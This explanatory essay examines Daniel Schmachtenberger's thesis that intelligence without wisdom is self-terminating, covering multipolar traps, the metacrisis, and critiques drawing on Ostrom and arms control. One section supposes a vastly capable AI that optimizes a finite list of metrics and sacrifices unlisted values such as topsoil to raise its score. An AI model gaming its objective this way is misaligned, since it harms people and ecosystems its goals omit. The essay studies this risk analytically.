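# Daniel Schmachtenberger's thesis that intelligence without wisdom is self-terminating

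## Who Schmachtenberger is and where the thesis comes from

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer and speaker on catastrophic risk, argues that intelligence without wisdom is self-terminating, meaning that its normal working destroys the conditions it needs to continue. He uses "intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals, whether a person, a market or a machine has it, and "wisdom" for the care for the whole that ought to set the goals and restrain their pursuit. He applies this to a civilization that keeps getting better at achieving narrow goals without a matching care for the whole.

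The phrase "intelligence without wisdom is self-terminating" summarizes Schmachtenberger's position and is not a quotation. His closest statement to it comes from a May 2023 conversation with Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. About an hour and 37 minutes in, Schmachtenberger asked whether "the 8 billion person thing", meaning the present world civilization, could continue without wisdom. "No," he answered. "It will self terminate." He blamed the path that civilization is on and the kind of people it trains its members to be, rather than anything in human biology.

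### Career and organizations

Schmachtenberger is a founder of the Civilization Research Institute, a nonprofit, and of its publication, the Consilience Project. According to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, the nonprofit works toward a global civilization mature enough to handle very powerful technology, and hopes to avoid both catastrophe and dystopia on the way. He also co-founded the Neurohacker Collective, a supplements company, and directed its research. In the summer of 2022, on Homegrown Humans' *Existential Risk*, he recalled being the first host of the company's podcast.

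The Consilience Project began with public sensemaking, the shared work of establishing what is true. Its main articles include *How to Mislead with Facts* and *Technology is Not Values Neutral*. Its writers publish anonymously, under a collective name. *About the Project* says this is so that readers judge the text rather than its author, and writers can speak without fear for their careers or hope of personal fame. The institute takes responsibility for the content, but an article does not necessarily represent the view of every team member. Schmachtenberger appears on the staff list under "Project Strategy".

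This makes it hard to tell which sentences are his. He described even the paper most closely tied to his name as a group effort, telling Hagens on The Great Simplification (2024) that "our team wrote it" and that he had "played a role".

He presents his ideas mainly in long podcast interviews. His 2023 conversation with Hagens lasted three and a half hours, and Hagens said in the introduction that they had not finished. Schmachtenberger also appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience (*Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*) with Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Conversations that long are loosely worded, and he renames his concepts from one interview to the next. Critics can find stronger and weaker versions of most of his claims, so the date and wording of each version matter.

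### From "generator functions" to wisdom

The early version of the thesis appears in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, an undated essay on Schmachtenberger's website, Civilization Emerging. The essay does not mention wisdom, but traces every catastrophic risk that humans cause to two "generator functions", underlying patterns that keep producing different kinds of danger.

One of the two is win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology. Companies, armies and states have always gained at the expense of rivals or of shared resources such as air and fisheries. Better technology increases the harm each round of competition can do and speeds up the development of still better technology, while a finite world can absorb only a limited amount of harm.

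The other pattern is that people replace complex systems with complicated ones, a distinction Schmachtenberger takes from the management theorist Dave Snowden. A complex system, such as a forest, organizes and repairs itself, and no model fully predicts it. Engineers can draw a complete blueprint of a complicated system, such as a machine, but it cannot repair itself. People build with materials taken from the living world and return waste that it cannot reuse, so resources run down and pollution builds up. The biosphere loses its ability to recover, and the built world becomes more fragile as it spreads because it depends on the biosphere.

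He traced both patterns to a single mismatch. Science has produced a good theory of causation, and with it enormous power, but ethics has not produced an equally solid theory of choice, so people have defaulted to game theory, the study of how to do well against other players. This is his later contrast between intelligence and wisdom in different words. He also stated the boldest form of his conclusion here, that a civilization which fails to deal with the two patterns "will inexorably self-terminate".

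He developed this version in interviews. In one, on Future Thinkers, he argued that humanity's accumulated best practices are mostly for winning win-lose games, and so have become part of the danger. That interview dates from 2018 or later, since he treats the Cambridge Analytica affair, a scandal over Facebook users' data, as recent news. In 2019 he laid out the argument on The Jim Rutt Show, in *Transcript of Episode 7*, and called it a "hard fork hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, either the generator functions stay in place and some catastrophe arrives, or people remove them and get a civilization unlike any before it. He left little room for an outcome between the two because he considers disaster overdetermined, meaning that if people prevent one war or one AI accident, another scenario soon takes its place. The argument depends heavily on this claim, because if the major risks had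 separate causes, governments could work through them one at a time, and nobody would need to redesign civilization.

Schmachtenberger gave his clearest definition of a self-terminating system in 2021, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*. He described it as one that is "debasing its own substrate", meaning that it uses up or spoils what it depends on. His example was an island whose people consume its resources faster than they can grow back. If the population is also growing, consumption accelerates until the resources run out. Past empires fell in such ways while their neighbors carried on, but since the invention of nuclear weapons, he argued, a failure can extend to the whole world.

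Fridman immediately raised the standard objection that people are clever and invent ways around shortages they see coming. Schmachtenberger agreed that there were grounds for optimism as well as pessimism. But he replied that overconsumption is only one way for a system to end itself, and that the good outcomes require avoiding every catastrophe. His logic is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely any of the catastrophes is, and "inexorably" is justified only if the likelihood is close to certainty.

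The terms "intelligence" and "wisdom" become prominent in Schmachtenberger's 2023 conversation with Hagens, which organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) dates to 17 May. The conversation brought together two lines of work. When the two men met in Washington about two or three years earlier, Hagens wanted to talk about energy and money, and Schmachtenberger about existential risk and AI. By the summer of 2022, on Homegrown Humans, Schmachtenberger was already repeating Hagens's point that the size of the world economy closely tracks the energy it uses.

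Hagens's central idea is that the world economy behaves as a superorganism, a single growth-seeking system that nobody steers. Households, companies and states organize around profit, and profits add up to gross domestic product, which requires energy, materials and technology. Markets determine what the whole system does, and market prices leave out most of the damage it causes. Banks create money when they lend, but they don't create the money borrowers will need to pay interest, so Hagens argues that the economy must keep growing to service its debts. Some economists dispute this step. Much of the growth depends on fossil fuels, which people burn millions of times faster than they formed.

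Schmachtenberger treated the superorganism as another name for the forces behind his own list of risks, and also for Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competitive traps that leave every competitor worse off. This equates the ideas a little too quickly, because Hagens starts from energy and Schmachtenberger from incentives. Plentiful clean power would ease part of Hagens's worry but would not affect an arms race.

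In the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger also shifted the emphasis of his argument from rivalry to goals. He now said that human-caused problems come from a growing ability to achieve goals without choosing goals that are good in the long term and for everyone affected. A well-meaning agency with a short list of targets can therefore cause such problems too. It was Hagens who asked whether the gap between narrow and wide goals might be the difference between intelligence and wisdom, and Schmachtenberger later made similar remarks.

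A fourth version replaces both sets of terms with a contrast between immature and mature progress. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) is dated 16 July, but Hagens and Schmachtenberger had already discussed the paper in The Great Simplification's *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress* (2024), a podcast recorded on 5 May and released on 5 June. The podcast uses "authentic" for what the paper calls "mature" progress. Progress is immature when people count the benefit they intended and ignore the externalities, the harms that fall on others.

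The paper opens with leaded gasoline. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, proposed a lead compound to stop engines from knocking. It worked, but it also put a nerve poison into the air for a century, until the last country banned it for cars in 2021. A 2015 assessment put humanity's loss at nearly one billion IQ points. The main case study is artificial fertilizer, which allowed farmers to feed far more people but did wide damage to health and the biosphere. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) took a similar approach, with charts of fertilizer use and plastics production.

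The 2024 wording is in one respect more careful than before. It predicts damage that "either destroys or significantly degrades civilization", which is much easier to defend than a prediction that civilization will terminate. But a few lines earlier, the same paper also includes the stronger claim that the side effects of technology will end civilization if the current trajectory holds.

### The metacrisis

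Schmachtenberger calls the whole predicament the metacrisis. The Consilience Project uses the word for a set of interconnected problems, including ecological damage, fragile supply chains and geopolitical instability, together with the dynamics that cause them. Schmachtenberger himself emphasizes these shared causes, whereas "polycrisis" commonly refers to many crises that happen at once and make each other worse.

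Schmachtenberger did not coin the word "metacrisis". The writer Jonah Wilberg traces its history in *Metacrisis*, beginning with the Club of Rome, an international group known for its warnings about economic growth. In 1970 the group described a "meta-system of problems", which it called the *problematique*, and argued that breaking reality into separate, well-bounded problems was part of the trouble. The word "metacrisis" appeared in roughly its present sense in 2011, in a paper on innovation and sustainability by Lane and van der Leeuw. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises had a common origin in the way society organizes innovation.

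A 2015 anthology on metatheory, the attempt to join many theories into one framework, used the word "metacrisis" in a different sense. The book grew out of conferences between followers of two such frameworks, Ken Wilber's integral theory and Roy Bhaskar's critical realism. Its editors wanted a term that covered the "interior" side of the crises, including worldviews, religion and how people make meaning. The philosopher of education Zak Stein, who contributed a chapter, later founded the Consilience Project and the institute with Schmachtenberger. In 2022 Stein described the metacrisis as a failure to pass culture from one generation to the next, and said the most pressing problems were "in our heads". Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who co-founded the organization Perspectiva, had described its emotional, epistemic, educational and spiritual aspects in 2021.

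Wilberg sorts these accounts by where they locate the root cause. Stein and Rowson stress inner causes, in culture and the psyche, while Schmachtenberger stresses outer ones, above all incentives that punish restraint. Wilberg reads him as combining the metatheorists' term with the game theory and concern about existential risk found among Alexander's readers, the "rationalist" community. The practical difference is large. On the outer account, if an AI company adopted a culture of wisdom and careful governance, a faster and less careful rival would take its market, and the new culture would change nothing. In a 2023 discussion with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, Schmachtenberger accepted that psychological causes matter but questioned whether education for wisdom could work at scale while competition works against it.

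Rowson defends the inner account by drawing on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied real communities that had escaped such traps. He argues that collective-action problems have emotional, educational and spiritual roots, so inner change is one way to weaken the incentives. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell go further, arguing that modern beliefs, such as faith in material progress and the separateness of humans from nature, are more fundamental than the incentives.

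Schmachtenberger's position is less one-sided than the label "outer" suggests. On The Great Simplification, he described a loop in which wiser people build different societies, and those societies raise wiser people. The task is to get the loop moving in the right direction. By his own argument, a call to personal improvement would fail unless incentives also changed, though his emphasis on the word "wisdom" makes it easy to mistake his thesis for such a call.

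### Sagan, Amodei and Harris

The worry predates Schmachtenberger. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "technological adolescence", the stage when a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned to handle its power. Schmachtenberger used the phrase in 2021 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when Fridman asked him what alien observers would make of human history. He said they would probably conclude that this was one of the planets that blow themselves up before reaching the stars. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used Sagan's phrase in a 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The metaphor is more hopeful than Schmachtenberger's thesis, because most adolescents mature naturally, whereas he argues that civilization must be deliberately redesigned.

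Harris has brought a version of the idea to the largest audience. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and was the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that reached more than 100 million people. He also appears in *The AI Doc*, which opened in theaters on 27 March 2026. Two days before it opened, on The Great Simplification (2026), he delivered a mock news report from an imagined world where people had noticed that they were handing out power without the wisdom and responsibility to match. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) published on 2 April, he said that "intelligence is different than wisdom" and cited Schmachtenberger, "a dear friend of mine", for this distinction. Harris, Hagens and Rowson all appear in an older list of the Consilience Project's team and advisers, so their agreement with Schmachtenberger is not independent support for the thesis.

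Harris's version would also require smaller changes. Asked whether wisdom could be programmed, he answered that in some ways it could, because wisdom lies in asking how people should design a technology. His example was autoplaying video. No company can drop it without putting itself at a disadvantage to competitors that keep it, so a rule would have to bind them all, and an ordinary legislature could pass one. Schmachtenberger told Rutt in 2019 that the changes he had in mind extended to "the axioms of what we think of as civilization", including separate nation-states and private balance sheets.

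## What he means by intelligence and wisdom

Schmachtenberger uses both words in a technical sense, and much of the dispute about his thesis depends on how he defines them. He defines them most fully in the 2023 conversation with Hagens.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Some encyclopedias define intelligence as formal reasoning, and others as information processing. In the organism.earth transcript, Schmachtenberger chooses to define it as the ability to achieve goals, because competition rewards that ability and companies build AI systems to have it.

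The definition covers things without a mind. A slime mold has no brain, but it rearranges itself to get what it needs, and so does a termite colony. A chimpanzee tries sticks until it finds one that gets larvae out of a hole. He argues that humans are distinguished by abstraction that builds on itself, so that each tool helps people invent others. Beavers build dams much as they did ten thousand years ago, while people live quite differently. He adds that this ability gives humans no greater right to exist, and that a whale's experience might be deeper than a person's.

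A chess engine has the same ability for a single kind of goal. Programmers fed earlier engines human games and opening theory. Google later built a system that started with only the rules and the definition of a win, and it could beat those engines after playing against itself for a few hours. Such power is unusually safe in chess because the rules define winning exactly and nothing outside the game is at stake.

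Schmachtenberger also applies the definition to markets. Near the end of the conversation he described companies, states and the world economy as "a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on human minds as well as computers. Profit leads some people to look for new ways of turning the world into money, and others to exploit whatever the first group finds. A few minutes later, though, he listed whether the market is a superintelligence among the questions he and Hagens had not finished answering.

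The market is the least convincing of his examples. Programmers write a chess engine's goal into it, but nobody does this for the world economy, and Schmachtenberger himself describes growth as a side effect of people pursuing their own separate goals. His thesis doesn't depend on the market having a goal, because those separate goals could do the damage on their own.

### The three parts of wisdom

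Schmachtenberger describes a goal as "a narrow thing for a narrow set of agents" that covers a limited time and a fixed number of variables. On The Great Simplification, he gave the example of an agency that fights world hunger. Its budget and its leaders' jobs depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilizers and pesticides raise that number, but they can also damage topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the ocean. Leaders who refuse to use them risk being replaced by people who will, so the harm occurs even if everyone involved means well.

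For Schmachtenberger, wisdom begins with perceiving wholes. People plan with simplified models of the world, and may not notice the harm they do to whatever those models leave out. His example is a modern diet that provides plenty of calories but few micronutrients. Someone can overeat on it for years and still be malnourished, because the body can't turn extra calcium into the magnesium it lacks.

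The second part is choosing goals that serve the whole. Schmachtenberger illustrates this with the Sabbath, a day when people stop pursuing their goals and have time to ask which are worthwhile.

The third part is restraint, and he credits a friend, Samantha Sweetwater, with the view that no definition of wisdom is worth anything without it. The Sabbath is also an example of restraint, because it binds everyone at once and so prevents people who would work seven days a week from getting ahead of the rest. In a 2024 discussion with Hagens, Schmachtenberger gave another example, saying that when the Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest developed better hooks and longer lines, their rules required them to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish. Such a rule would prevent the rebound effect, the rise in use that often follows a gain in efficiency. He cited no source for the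 example, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

### What he takes from Bohm and McGilchrist

The emphasis on wholes comes partly from the physicist David Bohm. Schmachtenberger recommends Bohm's recorded conversations with the spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti, and says Bohm traced humanity's problems to a consciousness that perceives parts instead of wholes. People who see the world this way can harm one part while benefiting another, either because they don't realize they are causing harm or because they know and don't care. Better science would help a farmer who doesn't know that fertilizer runoff kills fish, but not one who already knows and doesn't mind.

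McGilchrist's book *The Master and His Emissary* describes how the two abilities should relate. The book is about the two hemispheres of the brain, but Schmachtenberger leaves out the anatomy. In his retelling, wisdom is the "master", the capacity to perceive an undivided whole directly, without words or models. Intelligence is the "emissary", the capacity to see each thing in terms of its use for some goal and to work out how to get more of it. The emissary ought to serve the master but has become powerful enough to take over. Schmachtenberger recalls McGilchrist answering "Exactly" to his suggestion that this takeover is the cause of the metacrisis.

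The idea of direct perception is the hardest part to defend. Human senses also select and simplify, and a person can feel deeply connected to nature and still be wrong about what a pesticide will do. Schmachtenberger partly allows for this. He says serving the whole takes "calculus" as well as care, meaning an effort to work out the effects of one's actions, along with the humility to know that nobody will ever do this properly.

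### Why no list of measures is safe to optimize without limit

In his central argument, about two hours and 49 minutes into the conversation, Schmachtenberger asks what goal would be worth giving to a machine that is vastly better than people at achieving goals. It can't be gross domestic product, because war and addiction can increase it. A planner could add measures of inequality, carbon emissions and so on, up to a hundred measures, but something that matters would still be missing, and the machine could damage it to improve the score. He concludes, "The metric set that is definable is not the right metric set."

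A made-up example shows how this works. A government scores two policies on income and carbon, and nobody has thought to measure topsoil.

| | Income | Carbon | Total on the list | Topsoil (not on the list) | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +5 | +5 | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Policy B | +4 | +4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An optimizer that counts only the items on the list picks A, by 10 points to 8, which leaves the world 18 points worse off than B would have. If the government adds topsoil to the list, the optimizer picks B. But suppose someone then proposes policy C, which scores +6 on income and +6 on carbon, leaves topsoil alone and does 20 points of damage to pollinators. C beats B on the longer list, by 12 to 8, although its full total is −8.

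Greater optimization power makes the problem worse. Someone who compares only a few policies might never find one like A or C, but a machine that searches millions is much more likely to find policies that score well by sacrificing something that isn't on the list. This is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

The argument shows that no finite list guarantees safety under unlimited optimization, but not that optimizing a reasonable list usually ends in disaster. The unlisted effects may be small or even beneficial, and a government can exercise restraint by settling for a score that is good enough or revising the list when trouble appears. A government that knows it has left something out, but not what, has good reason to move slowly, because small steps give it time to discover the omission.

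Schmachtenberger also uses the argument to give another definition of wisdom, as the gap between the choice based on the weighted list and "what you should actually do". In the example, following the list would lead the government to choose A when it should choose B. Within about a minute, he also describes wisdom as the ability to notice this gap, which is more precise because the gap itself is a fact about the policies.

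### Hard cases

Pursuing a narrow goal can turn out well or badly, depending largely on the side effects. The campaign against smallpox had a very narrow goal, to reduce cases of one disease to zero. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, which benefits everyone, including people not yet born. The insecticide DDT also did a narrow job well, killing mosquitoes, but it caused widespread damage to wildlife.

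Schmachtenberger can accept this, because he makes an exception for "synergistic satisfiers", meaning achievements that don't make something else worse. Smallpox eradication also had a natural end point, zero cases, whereas people can always try to raise incomes or crop yields further. Even so, the campaign had a harmful effect that case counts don't measure. Once vaccination stopped, new generations grew up without immunity, which made any remaining stock of the virus more dangerous as a weapon.

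Good intentions without skill are a different problem. Suppose volunteers who care about a whole river valley and want nothing for themselves misjudge the water flow and flood a village. They have the care that Schmachtenberger asks for but lack the "calculus". He also criticizes people who feel connected to the whole and then "simply drop out", because this does nothing to change the world's course. In his view, wisdom has to direct intelligence but can't replace it, so a wise civilization could still fail.

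Schmachtenberger gives the example of a person committed to telling the truth at any cost, who would have to tell Nazis at the door that Jews were hiding in the house. He concludes that "the optimization of any value by itself can end up looking like evil". He thinks values correct one another. Someone who is kind but not honest, for instance, fails an addict who needs to hear that they have a problem.

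The case extends his argument from measures to values, but hardly anyone would tell the Nazis the truth, so it gives little guidance on how to weigh values when thoughtful people disagree. The argument should also apply to restraint. Schmachtenberger acknowledges that if his daughter were dying of cancer, a call to slow down the technology that might save her would sound cruel.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

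If "wisdom" just means whatever prevents collapse, it is trivially true that a civilization without wisdom will collapse. The definition of wisdom as a gap is open to a similar objection, because "what you should actually do" depends on a right answer already existing, and the definition gives no way to find it.

Schmachtenberger doesn't treat wisdom and survival as the same thing. He says that cultures which planned seven generations ahead lost wars to less restrained rivals, and denies that China's takeover of Tibet showed Tibetan culture to be worse. He also links wisdom to things an outsider could observe, such as a rule that limits fishing. Researchers could identify societies with such rules before looking at what became of them, and might find that these societies lasted no longer than others. That would test the claim for past societies, but testing it for the present world civilization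 is much harder, because there is only one.

### A machine that asks

Another objection is that part of what Schmachtenberger calls wisdom may be a form of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to defer to people and ask them questions.

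The topsoil example shows why. Suppose policy B is certain to be worth 8 points. Policy A is worth 10, but the machine estimates a 50% chance that it also does hidden harm worth 20. A is then worth either 10 or −10, an average of 0, so a machine acting alone would choose B and get 8. If it can first ask someone who knows about the soil, it will choose A when A is safe and B when it isn't, for an average of 9. The machine should therefore ask if asking itself lowers its score by less than one point, simply because this helps it achieve its goal.

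Schmachtenberger could reply that the method works only if the machine allows for the right kind of omission and can ask someone who knows the answer. If neither the machine nor anyone it consults has considered topsoil, it will confidently choose A. Someone must also decide whose preferences count, and a machine that perfectly serves a company with narrow goals will pursue those goals. The objection is still partly right, because caution and willingness to ask can follow from good reasoning under uncertainty. The line between intelligence and wisdom is therefore less sharp than the image of a master and an emissary suggests.

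### Vagueness and style

Schmachtenberger says he is defining the two terms "roughly", which makes it hard to tell whether a given person or institution is wise. He also says that wise choices can look stupid from a narrow perspective. This may be true, but he offers no clear way to tell those choices from ones that really are stupid.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that is easier to work with. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for solving problems that analytic techniques such as optimization can't handle. These problems may involve values that have no common scale, for example, or possible outcomes that nobody can list in advance.

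People manage such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal procedures. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". So people also need strategies for managing their own thinking, such as recognizing what they don't know, considering other perspectives and checking whether a result makes sense. One example in the article is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

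Psychologists already test this kind of reasoning by asking people to reflect on a social dilemma and having raters score the reflections against fixed criteria. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems new, detailed versions of these dilemmas and judging the reasoning as well as the outcome. They caution that such tests are only a start and can't replace real-world experience.

Their definition is more precise than Schmachtenberger's, but it leaves out much of what he cares about. Another of their examples of wisdom is a political consultant who tries to get his candidate elected by imagining that the candidate has lost and asking why. Schmachtenberger lists getting "our side elected" among goals that seem good but are narrow, so by his standards the consultant may be intelligent but not wise. The two accounts are not entirely opposed, since Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that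 most models of wisdom also treat concern for the common good as central.

Schmachtenberger's claims about wisdom are very hard to check without some kind of test, such as a checklist. He could argue that an exact checklist would just be another finite list. That is a good reason not to maximize the score on it, but people could still use it to examine a decision.

Critics have also attacked his circle's vocabulary, especially the word "sensemaking". In *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, a film released by the media company Rebel Wisdom, Hall, Schmachtenberger and Wheal discuss what the word means and why it matters. Kavanagh and Browne (2022) mocked the discussion in *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall*, an episode of their podcast Decoding the Gurus. They compared defining the term to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall", and noted that some people nevertheless think sensemaking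 will solve all of humanity's problems. They also mocked Hall's view that no one can simply be told what it is. This criticism doesn't apply to Schmachtenberger's definition of intelligence, which is short and clear, but it partly applies to his use of "wholeness".

Readers on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have made similar complaints. In the thread *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, one reader found few written sources and few ways to "define and interrogate" the metacrisis. Even *The root cause*, a sympathetic dialogue posted on the same forum, includes a character who finds the movement's jargon "impenetrable". Her employee agrees, but says that effective altruism struck him the same way at first. One commenter thought that people in the sensemaking scene were less precise than effective altruists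 but open to ideas that effective altruists might miss. The commenter doubted that they had the tools to tell which of their ideas were good.

Schmachtenberger's admirers have a different impression of how he speaks, and *Metacrisis* describes his video interviews as "highly articulate". Individual passages are often clear, but he gives his account of wisdom in pieces over more than two hours of conversation and leaves listeners to work out how the pieces fit together.

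## Why competition without wisdom is said to destroy civilization

Schmachtenberger's 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification contains the whole argument, though not in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs:

1. Tools that serve narrow goals give their users an advantage.
2. Rivals must therefore adopt these tools or lose.
3. People who pursue narrow goals push costs onto others.
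4. Technology has turned those costs from local into planetary ones.
5. So many routes to catastrophe now exist that blocking one of them buys little time.
6. Only binding agreements can stop the race, and between states nobody can enforce them.

He concludes that civilization will end itself unless wisdom, in his sense of care for the whole, restrains the pursuit of narrow goals.

Schmachtenberger illustrates the first two steps with the plow. In his story, a people hunt buffalo, spare the calves and believe in the animal's spirit. To plow a field, they would have to castrate a bull and whip it all day, which he thinks nobody could do while holding that belief. If they refuse, they grow less food than neighbors who use the plow, and those neighbors store a surplus, have more children and get through the hard years. The plow becomes "obligate", his word for a technology that people cannot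 refuse without losing to those who use it. He told Hagens that events didn't happen exactly this way anywhere, so the story explains the mechanism but is not evidence for it.

### Moloch and the multipolar trap

The plow story describes a multipolar trap, in which each competitor does something that harms them all because whoever abstains loses. The best-known account is by Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks that nobody wants. Alexander argues that incentives produce these things without anyone intending them.

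One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the pollution from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, every farm earns $700. Then one owner switches his off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, profits return to zero.

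Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and even cancer. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out or copy them. Eventually nobody is ahead and the sacrificed value is gone. He names four things that have limited such traps: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Technology can weaken these protections. For instance, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but not once a machine can pick the coffee.

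Schmachtenberger adopts Alexander's account of the trap, including its name and the idea that technology makes it worse. But while Alexander mostly fears a future that continues without art, love or even consciousness, Schmachtenberger argues that the competition can't continue, because it uses up the soil, fisheries and climate that the competitors depend on. He also traces the rivalry to narrow goals. People want a little more surplus for their own security, which makes their neighbors less secure, so the neighbors want more too.

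Alexander and Schmachtenberger also disagree about the solution. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to end all such competition. Schmachtenberger thinks that much central power would also be a disaster.

Schmachtenberger's favorite example of a rule that stops a race is the Sabbath, which binds everyone at once. A penalty removes the temptation to break such a rule. On Alexander's lake, a fine of more than $299 a month would make it cheaper for Steve to run his filter than to turn it off. Schmachtenberger says the biblical death penalty was so severe that people would never have to use it. In the Book of Numbers, however, a man is stoned for gathering sticks on the Sabbath.

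The history of the Sabbath is also hard to reconcile with his argument. For many centuries Jewish communities kept it as minorities among people who traded on Saturdays, and they had no power to stop that trade. The plow example implies that they should have given up the custom or disappeared.

### When restraint survives

Several writers think Alexander's picture is too bleak. *Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the conclusions people draw from it as "quite gloomy". Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are even 5% less selfish. Nintil also points out that most real dilemmas repeat, which gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate.

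The lake shows how. Suppose all the owners run their filters until someone cheats, and then all switch them off for good. Steve gains $299 in the month he cheats but loses $700 in every later month. If δ is the chance each month that the game continues for another month, cheating doesn't pay when

299 ≤ 700 × δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.30. A business that expects to be there next month easily meets this condition.

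The threat is clumsy, though, because one of the thousand owners has to notice that Steve's filter is off, and then they must all ruin themselves to punish him. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom described how real communities solve this problem. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half of each fine. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots and had a reason to watch for trespassers.

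Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, including clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found the features well supported. Ostrom also described failures, such as other Turkish fisheries where rival groups of fishers never agreed on rules.

Ostrom's work refutes the claim that restraint always loses. Schmachtenberger can accept this, because he says that traps really took hold only when societies grew too large for everyone to know one another and for liars to get caught. Her cases had up to about 15,000 users, far more than can know one another, but each lay within a single country.

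Schmachtenberger can reply more convincingly by pointing to conquest. The calculation about the lake assumes that cheaters will face their victims again, but if a country can destroy its rival by breaking an agreement once, nobody is left to punish it. His argument about the plow therefore applies most strongly to war and least to neighbors who can't get rid of each other.

Hagens also objected that although selfish individuals may beat cooperative ones within a group, cooperative groups beat selfish groups. This only partly answers Schmachtenberger's argument, since groups can cooperate in order to fight better. His example is Christianity, whose founder preached forgiveness. He says the versions that told believers to kill enemies and convert outsiders won because they left fewer rivals, not because they were truer.

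### Agreements between states

Schmachtenberger says a government can protect a national forest because its police are stronger than any logging company. Governments have no such power above them, and each must worry that the others are secretly cheating.

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes manage without one. They adopted the treaty in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated almost 99% of the banned substances. Scientists projected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a shared fund paid poorer countries to switch. In 2018, scientists reported that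 emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Nuclear arms control has a more mixed record. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But the United States left that treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. China's arsenal is growing, and 12,000 warheads are still enough for a catastrophe.

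These cases contradict the claim that nobody can enforce agreements between states. Schmachtenberger partly concedes this when he describes mutually assured destruction as an arrangement in which "winning equals losing", since fear of retaliation works without a world police force.

A narrower claim is still defensible, that governments are much worse at restraining competition when compliance is expensive or hard to check. CFCs were easier to control because only a few companies made them and those companies could develop substitutes. Limits on missiles could be checked because silos are hard to hide from satellites. But governments signed a climate convention in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Secret research would be even harder to police than emissions.

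### Who pays the costs

Schmachtenberger argues that pursuing narrow goals harms others. Inventors aim to benefit their customers directly, but those customers (the "total addressable market" in business terms) almost never include everyone the invention affects. A company that paid the full cost of clean production and renewable materials would have to charge more than its rivals and would lose its customers. He says of paying that full cost that "either everybody has to or nobody can".

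But benefits spill over too, as when a vaccine protects people who never took it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. Externalities alone therefore don't show that progress does net harm.

Schmachtenberger answers that the harms will reach tipping points, beyond which the benefits won't matter even to the people who receive them. Cheap food is little use to anyone once the soil and climate that produce it have failed. This argument depends mostly on his claim that the damage has become planetary.

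Evidence from environmental science supports that claim. In 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that humanity had crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits meant to keep the Earth in the stable state in which civilization developed. The ozone layer was one of the two still within its limit. However, crossing a boundary means that the risk of serious harm is rising, not that collapse is predicted.

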